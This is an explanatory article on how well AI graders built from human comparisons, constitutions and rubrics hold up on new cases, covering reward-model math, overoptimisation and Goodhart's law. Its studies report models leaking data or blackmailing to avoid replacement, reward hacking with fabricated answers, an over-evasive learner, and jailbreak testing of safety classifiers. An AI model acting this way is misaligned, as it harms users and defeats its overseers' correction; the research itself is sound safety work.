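# How reliable AI graders built from human principles and judgements are on new cases

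## How an AI grader is built and what makes a case new

An AI grader is an AI system that scores or ranks the outputs of another AI model. Developers use graders mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each one and shifts towards the answers that scored well. A training run needs too many scores for people to give them all. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a grader to supply the scores when training an assistant at the AI company Anthropic, drawing on about 1.28 million prompts (questions or requests) and 135,296 human comparisons of answers.

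Some graders are reward models, which are language models trained on comparisons or ratings to give each answer a single number. Others are LLM judges, which are language models that read an answer along with written instructions and return a verdict. The score a grader gives is called the proxy score, and the model that trains on these scores is called the learner. True quality is what the people who specified the grader would conclude about the answer if they had full information.

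A grader's score is a proxy for true quality, and it can match true quality on familiar material but not on a new case. A new case is one that differs in subject, author, style or difficulty from the cases developers used to build and check the grader. When score and quality don't match, the grader's verdict may be mistaken, or the model trained on its scores (the learner) may behave badly. Evidence about one problem is weak evidence about the other, because a grader with scattered errors can still train a good learner, and a learner can do well on tasks where nobody has tested the grader.

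Developers take the grader's standard from human comparisons, from a constitution or from a rubric.

### Human comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward model behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

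The step from comparisons to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two items. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength $p$ greater than zero, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, gives

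$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88.

Training then adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that the labellers made. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

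$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if the chosen answer is two points below, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections.

Adding the same constant to every score changes neither formula, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. A comparison also records only which answer was better, even when both were poor.

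The labels are noisy too. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers from the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labellers with 69.6%. These graders did fairly well, since their accuracy was close to the rate at which people agree. But the test changed the labellers and kept the kinds of prompt and answer much the same, so it is weak evidence about new cases.

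### A constitution

A constitution is a written set of principles for how an AI model should behave, which a grader can use to judge the model's outputs. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, which they describe as fairly ad hoc. Before using a grader, they had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained the learner's starting version on the rewrites.

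One of the items that they wrote as demonstrations of the grading task shows how it works. A user asks for the weakest points in the human anatomy. Answer A lists the eyes, throat, knees and other places and describes how to strike each of them. Answer B names the same places and explains that little muscle or tissue protects them. An ordinary item of this sort passes through the procedure as follows:

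1. The learner's starting version writes two answers to the prompt.
2. The software draws one of the 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the less harmful answer, and describes it as the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be likelier to give.
3. A separate language model, the feedback model, reads the conversation, the principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question. In the demonstration the right choice is B, because it gives the facts without needless detail on how to attack someone.
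4. The probabilities that the feedback model attaches to the two options become the label. If it gives B a probability of 0.8, the label is 0.8 and not an outright win.
5. A reward model, which the paper calls a preference model, trains on many such labels. With a label of 0.8 the loss is lowest when B's score leads by 1.39 points, the lead at which the Bradley-Terry formula returns 0.8.
6. The learner trains on the reward model's scores.

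In another version, the feedback model reasons in writing before it chooses. After this reasoning it usually favors one option strongly, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clipped the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without clipping, the models trained on this feedback gave more extreme responses. The final reward model was trained on 182,831 comparisons made in this way and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness only.

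The principles reach the learner through two models. The feedback model has to interpret a principle correctly in each pair, and the reward model, which receives no principle as input, has to extend the pattern in the labels to answers outside the data. The reward model may therefore score a new case wrongly even when the wording of a principle covers it. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used much the same procedure with a constitution that amounted to doing what is best for humanity. They acknowledge the drawback that such a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model.

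### A rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a single task, each of which the grader marks as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. An LLM judge then checked the learner's answer against each criterion. With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the score is

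$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They phrased the pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives undesirable properties a negative weight and awards the points when the judge finds the property absent, which has the same effect.

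Suppose a patient describes chest pain and the rubric has four criteria: the answer recognises a likely heart attack (essential), tells the patient to call an ambulance (important), asks about family history (optional) and avoids recommending exercise (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that misses the heart attack but meets the other three criteria earns 1.9 of the 2.9, a score of 0.66. If that is too generous, the weights can be changed, but Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights hard to tune and sometimes brittle. In their alternative, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. Learners trained on the overall mark did best in the paper's tests.

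Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution and a rubric as the same object at different levels of generality. A constitution sets the standard before any particular task is known, and a rubric adapts that standard to one task. They note that a fixed constitution assumes its principles transfer across inputs, whereas a rubric method depends on both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it. Because each new task gets a new rubric, much of the difficulty shifts to writing the rubric.

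The medical experiments give some idea of how much rubric writing matters. When the rubric-writing model had no reference answer, judges using its rubrics matched human preferences less often. The learner also did worse, scoring 32.0% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations marked with physicians' rubrics, compared with 35.9% when the rubric-writing model had reference answers. Genuinely new cases often have no reference answer yet.

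### How the score trains the learner

Whatever the source of the score, the training objective usually has the same shape:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the learner, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and the first term is the average score of the learner's answers. The second term penalizes the learner for moving away from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far the learner's outputs have moved, and the developer sets the strength of the penalty with the number $\beta$. If the learner becomes ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the penalty on that answer is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of ten, or about $2.3\beta$.

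Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. The penalty grows with the model's distance from the starting model, whether or not the change made its answers better.

The objective also has an exact solution. A model flexible enough to reach it would give each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores two points higher than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it as it was before training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 55. Real training runs stop short of this solution, but it shows how a modest difference in scores can become a large difference in behaviour.

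### Four kinds of new case

A case can be new because of its subject. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so a request in another language was new to the reward model in this sense. Ouyang and colleagues report that the learner still sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about computer code. These findings about the learner are encouraging, but they don't show whether the reward model would have ranked two such answers correctly. Kundu and colleagues tested a grader more directly. They wrote principles against five traits, including a stated desire for power, and then checked the reward model on related traits that the principles did not name, such as a stated desire to keep options open.

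A case can be new because its author or style is new, even if its subject is familiar. A reward model trained on answers from one family of models may have to score answers from another family or from a person. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and labellers' biases. A change of style alters those features without changing the substance.

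Some cases are too hard for the human labellers to judge, such as a long proof or a large program with a subtle fault. A developer can check a grader on a new subject by hiring people who know it and comparing their verdicts with the grader's, but this comparison is unreliable on the harder cases because the labellers may prefer an answer that only looks right. Bai and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they proposed AI supervision for systems at or beyond human level, on the conditions that the supervisor's capability can grow in proportion to that of the model it supervises and that the supervisor stays aligned with the intended goals.

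Finally, training produces new cases. The learner's answers change in response to the scores, and after enough training they no longer resemble the answers the developers used to build the grader. Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the comparison pairs and to start the learner, so that the two sets of answers would be alike, "at least during early phases" of reinforcement learning. Learners that they trained for too long answered harmful requests too harshly, or added stock phrases of reassurance to most of these answers, though no labeller had asked for them. The InstructGPT team could collect new comparisons on the current learner and train a new reward model, but most of their comparisons still came from models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning.

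Users bring unfamiliar subjects and styles more or less by chance, but training favors outputs that the grader scores highly. If the grader overrates some type of answer and the model being trained happens to produce it, the high score makes that type more common. An error too rare to affect an accuracy test can therefore come to dominate the model's behavior.

### Why labelled examples leave new cases open

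A grader's good fit to human judgements does not determine how it will grade new cases. For example, suppose that a developer collects pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and that the correct answer happens to be 100 words longer in every pair. Careful labellers choose the correct answer 88% of the time.

One possible grader gives two points for correctness and ignores length, while another gives two points for every 100 words and ignores correctness. Both put the correct answer two points ahead in every pair and assign probability 0.88 to the labellers' choice, so their losses are identical. The same is true of any grader whose weight for correctness and weight per 100 words add up to two.

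If the correct answer is 100 words shorter than the wrong one, the correctness grader still scores it two points higher and picks it with probability 0.88, while the length grader scores it two points lower and picks it with probability 0.12. A grader that gives one point to each feature scores both answers equally and picks each with probability 0.5.

Adding ten million more pairs in which the correct answer is also the longer one would not help. The usual precaution of setting some pairs aside as a test would not help either, because the correct answer is also the longer one in those pairs. A few pairs in which the labeller chooses a short correct answer over a long wrong one would help a great deal, because on each of them the correctness grader has a loss of 0.13 and the length grader a loss of 2.13. However, the developer has to think of length as a possible problem before looking for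 such pairs, and real answers differ in far more than two respects.

The size of the gap in the learner depends on $\beta$. Suppose that, for some question, the starting model gives the short correct answer and the long wrong one equally often. At the exact solution with $\beta = 1$, a learner trained with the correctness grader gives the correct answer 88% of the time, and one trained with the length grader gives it 12%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figures are 98% and 2%. For a given $\beta$, the KL penalty is the same for both learners because they have moved equally far from the starting model in opposite directions.

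None of this proves that real reward models end up grading by length. Developers build them from language models already trained on a great deal of text, and that training may favour some of the patterns that fit the labels over others. Experiments are needed to find out which. A written instruction to prefer the correct answer does rule out grading by length in principle, which is much of the appeal of constitutions and rubrics. But the judge must still recognise a correct answer when it is short, and if developers then train a reward model on the judge's verdicts, the same ambiguity can return.

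### Where researchers disagree

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this. Some hold that written principles carry over to new cases, because a capable language model can work out what a principle requires where no example exists. Others hold that a grader fails once a developer trains a model against it, however accurate it was beforehand. A third group would rather reward results that can be checked without any grader's opinion, such as a proof that compiles. A fourth expects every grader to develop faults but thinks developers can keep it reliable by repairing it. These groups disagree about whether a grader built from human judgements stays accurate on unfamiliar cases, and whether one that works from a written rule applies it consistently in new ones. They also disagree about what happens to true quality as a model trains for a higher score, and whether the model starts to act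 on a belief about what the grader rewards, even where that conflicts with what the user or developer wants.

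## The view that written principles carry over to new cases

Before a language model is trained as an assistant, it learns to predict a vast body of text, much of which concerns harm, honesty and fairness. Researchers who expect written principles to carry over to new cases think this pretraining already enables the model to tell an honest answer from a misleading one on many subjects, so a written principle only has to direct the model to use that ability.

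### Selecting a concept the model already has

The argument addresses the problem that the correctness grader and the length grader fit the same labels equally well. An instruction to prefer the correct answer can distinguish between them, provided the model has a concept of correctness and connects the word "correct" with it.

Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts that might explain a set of labels. If each label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels would be enough to find the right one, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Real labels are less informative, because most ordinary cases would get the same label under any of the candidates. A written principle identifies the right concept directly, and it applies equally to cases nobody has labeled.

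The argument is stronger when principles come with reasons. A rule against naming drug doses gives the wrong result when a nurse asks how much antidote to give a poisoned patient. A model that has also learned that the rule is meant to prevent poisoning can work out that it should answer, even if whoever wrote the rule never thought of nurses.

Some support for this view comes from experiments on bad behaviour. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how Owain Evans and his co-authors trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, after which it gave dangerous or immoral advice on unrelated subjects. Training a model to use 19th-century names for birds made it express 19th-century opinions about women. In both cases, a narrow set of examples seems to have brought out something broader that the model had learned in pretraining. Some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, took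 this as a hopeful sign that a few good examples might bring out a general concept of the good in the same way. But Astral Codex Ten points out that a model is not very stable if a little bad code can push it one way and a little kindness can push it back.

A model may also understand a word differently from how its developers meant it. Kundu and colleagues warn that a model's reading of "good for humanity" will depend on culture and will probably vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal interpretation, adds that the reading may favour perspectives common in the training data, and that developers would struggle to detect this before release.

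### Judgement and rules in the developers' documents

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its assistant, Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Both are long documents that describe how the companies' models should behave. Bai and colleagues worked from 16 short principles in 2022, whereas the 2026 revision of Claude's constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026).

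Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, attribute some of the differences between the two documents to a disagreement about how to guide a model. One approach teaches the model a clear set of rules. The other, which they associate with Claude's constitution, tries to cultivate values and judgement that the model can apply in context. Its supporters hope that a model that has learned why a rule exists can work out the right behaviour in cases the rule doesn't cover. Supporters of detailed rules reply that values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that more rules would cover more of those situations. Li and colleagues say that developers have mostly settled such questions by philosophical argument, though experiments can now test them.

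### A single principle

Kundu and colleagues tested an extreme version of the idea in 2023 with their constitution about the good of humanity. They wrote it as nine questions, such as which answer is less risky for humanity in the long run, and trained a reward model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the resulting labels. They trained a second reward model on the same prompts and answers, but labeled them using their principles against five specific traits, so any difference between the two graders came from the principles.

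The study tested both graders, which are reward models, on nine sets of paired answers. In each pair, one answer expressed a trait such as a desire for power and the other did not. Guessing would be right about half the time. The grader with the general principle did nearly as well on some traits as the one with specific principles. It was right only about 60% of the time on an AI's insistence on its own identity, perhaps because that trait has less to do with the good of humanity.

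A version of the general-principle grader trained on a wider set of 97,706 prompts did better than expected on ordinary harmful content, which its training data did not target. On 500 pairs of answers, chosen so that four crowdworkers agreed which was less harmful, it beat a reward model of the same size trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is direct evidence that a grader can apply a principle to a new subject.

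On the trait tests, however, the general principle worked only at the largest size, and accuracy jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. This fits the argument from pretrained concepts, because a small model may have no concept that matches the principle. Developers therefore cannot assume that a smaller, cheaper grader will apply the same principle equally well.

The researchers then trained learners with these graders. When the reward model's data also included human comparisons of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the learner nearly as harmless as one trained with the longer constitution from 2022, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. When the data contained no helpfulness comparisons, the learner became evasive after about 250 training steps and grew steadily less helpful. This evasive learner scored as the safest of the three on an automated measure of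 harmfulness, but not with crowdworkers, who had been told to mark evasive answers down. A grader that did well on a fixed test still produced a poor assistant when the researchers trained on it for too long.

### Rules with and without reasons

More recent studies have looked at what reasons add. Li and colleagues began with a small experiment on cheese preferences. They wanted a model to value affordable things, but the only examples they gave it were conversations stating preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or no general value at all.

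The team wrote one document that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, each on a large set of synthetic texts discussing a different document, and then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability texts preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The same examples led to different behaviour in new cases because the models had learned different reasons for them. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the study, notes that the texts have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

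A more realistic test had models act as a company's email agent. Each model discovered that the company might replace it, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data. The training conversations were short and included no situations like this. The table shows the share of tests in which the model misbehaved.

| Model | Before the new training | Conversations with written reasoning only | Texts about the principles, then conversations |
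|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage shrinks with enough data. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations with written reasoning to as many as 80,000, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misbehaviour with or without the texts. Reasons may therefore help partly by reducing the number of examples needed, though the test had become too easy to show any remaining difference.

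To compare reasons with rules, the team wrote three documents around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. Reasons did more than subrules to prevent one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The experiment therefore favours explained rules over bare ones, but it doesn't show that detailed rules should be dropped.

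*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar effect in a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. In tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations lowered that rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

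The team produced the better transcripts by adding instructions, later removed, that urged the assistant to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people. Those instructions probably changed more than the amount of reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. Stronger evidence comes from a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution. This dataset is less like the tests, where the model itself faces the dilemma, yet 3 million tokens of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the tests. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full procedure.

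In a separate experiment, training on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although neither the texts nor the stories resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that such training would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, so how these models behave when rewards conflict with the constitution is a separate question.

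Both teams tested the model being trained, not a grader. Li and colleagues trained on texts and example conversations without using a grader's scores as rewards, and Kutasov and colleagues did the same in most of their experiments. Their results show that a principle can shape what a model does in a new case, which is an important part of the argument from pretrained concepts. But the results don't measure how well a model judges another model's answers.

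### Principles supplied after training

The models in those experiments had trained on the principles they later had to follow. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn to work with principles in general, including ones it receives only when it is in use. Their method trains a model to draft an answer, criticise the draft against the principles it is given, and revise it. During training, each prompt came with a random selection from 125 principles, and an LLM judge rewarded drafts and revisions that followed the selected principles better.

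The researchers kept 16 other principles for testing and applied the method to five models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. This again mainly tests the learner. With the new principles, an LLM judge preferred the trained model to its untrained version in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the untrained version also received instructions to criticise and revise its drafts, the judge still preferred the trained model in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. The advantage was smaller for professional principles in finance, where the judge preferred one trained model to its untrained version in 51.5% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

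The LLM judge might be wrong, so the team hired 162 people to check it. Across the new principles, medicine and finance, the majority of annotators preferred the trained model in 85.3% of comparisons, and the judge preferred it in 91.3%. The paper breaks down the human votes for only one of the five models, Tulu-3-8B, at 85.1% over 158 comparisons. The judge also gave Tulu the highest win rates on the new principles, so 85% may be too high for the other four models.

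The new principles were not very unusual either. The researchers drew them from the same collection as the training principles, which includes requests for friendly or accessible answers. The trained models' final answers were also about twice as long as those of the untrained models that criticised and revised their drafts, though the win rates hardly changed when the researchers compared answers of similar length. With those reservations, the study shows that models can learn to apply principles they were not trained on.

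### A grader that people tried to defeat

Constitutional classifiers provide a harder test of the grader. These graders read a conversation with an AI model and block it if it contains dangerous content, such as help with making a chemical weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a constitution that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to write requests and answers of each kind, used software to translate and rephrase many of them, and trained the classifiers on the results. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field.

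Anthropic invited 405 people to look for such a method and offered up to $15,000 for success. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Some people extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. This early version refused many more harmless requests than later ones did.

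A later version of the classifiers was designed to be practical as well as strict. In automated tests that included new kinds of attack, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without them, so the classifiers stopped roughly 94% of the attempts that the model alone would have answered. They also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

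Anthropic acknowledges in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak in the first generation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then tested the design further and found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. They counted a method as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions. They replaced the two existing classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request that led to it. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries on that system, about half the previous rate, although two is a small number to base a rate on.

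The final system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unprotected model's. But experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. An LLM judge used rubrics to rate how detailed the extracted answers were, so these results depend partly on another grader.

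This is encouraging evidence that written principles carry over to new cases, and it comes from people who were deliberately looking for such cases. But a principle can cover a case that the grader still misses. The constitution already prohibited the content that got through, and the repair changed the information available to the classifier, so the fault was in how the classifier recognised forbidden content.

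### What good behaviour shows about the grader

The main objection to all this evidence is that a learner's good behaviour in new cases doesn't show that its grader judges those cases well. The learner may have acquired its principles from texts or example conversations, or it may have had them before the grader gave any scores. For example, when Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's own training to choose transcripts of good behaviour, the results were worse than with an LLM judge that only checked whether the assistant had resisted temptation. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated about proper conduct in these situations. The team eventually got good behaviour from Claude by other means, so testing Claude alone would not have revealed the reward model's fault.

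Defenders of the view can reply that the grader and the learner draw on the same concepts. Developers often build both from similar pretrained models, so a principle that leads one to the right concept should lead the other to it too. Judging whether an answer follows a principle may even be easier than writing one that does. In *Reflect*, an earlier paper, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are better at noticing when their answers violate a principle than at avoiding the violation. They base this on the improvement in answers after a model criticises and revises its own work.

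The later study on Reflect-Reasoning gives the reply some support. Tulu was first trained, without any rewards, on examples written with the help of a larger model, and it then beat its untrained version in 78.2% of comparisons on new principles. In a later stage of training, the untrained version served as the judge, so people didn't need to supply labels and no stronger model supplied the rewards. The figure rose to 89.2%, which suggests that Tulu's own judgements were good enough to improve it further.

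The same study's main LLM judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 73.0% to 78.9% of the time, at least as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But Bell and colleagues left legal questions out of the evaluation because they had trouble validating the judge on them. The judge's competence at applying principles in medicine and finance did not establish that it could apply them in law. Whether a judge applies the same rule consistently within one field is a separate question.

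Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, come closest to testing the reply directly, because the same model acts and judges. After each response, Claude assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1%. The researchers report that these assessments improve as models become more capable, as we would expect from the argument from pretrained concepts. But they compared the assessments with those of another AI system, which may miss the same harmful requests.

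A learner and a grader that share concepts can also make the same mistakes. If both misread a principle in the same way, the learner earns a high score for a wrong answer, and their agreement hides the error. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude had the same poor calibration as the reward model, in which case the grader would have approved conduct it should have corrected.

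## The view that a grader fails once a model is trained against it

Some researchers think that a grader's accuracy before training is weak evidence of how accurate it will remain once a model is trained against it. They start from Goodhart's law, the adage, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, exam results may be a fair measure of a school's teaching until the school's funding depends on them.

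*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend) is an inevitable consequence of training hard on a simplified score, not a bug in a particular grader. People care about many qualities in an answer, including its truth, tone and safety, and a grader reduces them all to one score. Very different answers can then earn the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one that looks like it. Training shifts the model towards whichever high-scoring answers it can produce most easily, and these may be the fabricated ones.

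People who hold this view don't exempt graders that work from written principles. A model trained on an LLM judge's scores learns from that judge's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. The judge may well have the right concept, as defenders of written principles claim, but it will sometimes misapply it, and training rewards the answers that benefit from those mistakes.

### Why the top-scoring answer is probably overrated

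The basic argument applies even when nobody trains a model. Suppose a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. A randomly chosen answer is as likely to be underrated as overrated. But if a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 on average, while the answer's true quality will be only about 1.8. The other half of the score is error, because choosing the highest score favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

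Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, an answer with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

In the example the two variances are equal, so on average half of the score reflects real quality. If the developer picks the best of 10,000 answers instead, the winning score rises to about 5.4 and its expected quality to 2.7. The gap between score and quality widens, but quality keeps rising. Random error of this kind can make the results worse than their scores suggest, but it can't make them worse than they were with less selection.

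Quality falls only if the grader makes its worst mistakes on answers that selection favours. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but contains a trick that earns it the top score. A developer who checks 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of seeing no trick answers. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten answers will get a trick answer about 0.1% of the time, but this rises to 63% when picking from 10,000. Mild selection therefore improves the answers, because the trick almost never turns up, while strong selection makes them worse.

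Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates these mechanisms. Random error produces the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law. In the "extremal" form, a relationship that held for ordinary answers no longer holds for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but the grader keeps rewarding length beyond it. In the "causal" form, a feature accompanies quality without producing it, and in the "adversarial" form, the model deliberately manipulates the grader. Gao and colleagues think the extremal form explains most of the decline in their own experiments.

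### Measuring the rise and fall of quality

Most later work on overoptimisation stems from those experiments. Tracing how quality changes during training takes far more human judgements than the researchers could afford, so they used the scores of a gold-standard grader, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, as a stand-in for true quality. This grader labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller grader and scored the results with the gold-standard grader. The design measures the quality of the optimised answers, not the smaller grader's accuracy on a fixed set of cases.

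The team optimised answers either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the grader picks the highest-scoring one. In both cases the gold-standard score rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the gold-standard score followed these curves:

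$$\text{best of } n:\;\; d\,(a-b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\;\; d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the grader and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how strongly the grader's errors reduce it. For best-of-$n$ sampling, quality peaks at a distance of $a/(2b)$, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than the starting model's. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at a distance of $e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain disappears entirely at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula probably does not hold very close to the starting model, where the curve's slope would be infinite.

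The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted new results well for $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger graders had a smaller $b$. On the best-of-$n$ curve, halving $b$ doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak. Training graders on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, and it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

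Some newer methods train the learner directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The problem therefore persists without a separate reward model, because the comparisons are still an incomplete record of what people want.

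### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (in this section $\sigma$ is a spread, not the logistic function). Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ measures how far the answers to different prompts overlap. Labellers compare $M$ pairs, which the developer chooses without knowing the answers' quality or the prompt to come. The learner then picks an answer to a new prompt, using the comparisons in any way it can, while its KL divergence from the starting model stays within a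 budget $K$. Its average gain in true quality obeys

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part of the bound that depends on the data takes six steps:

1. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. On average, at most $2pM$ of these suit the new prompt.
2. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. The learner can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those compared. Let $Z$ be that answer's quality minus $\mu$, or zero if no such answer beats the average.
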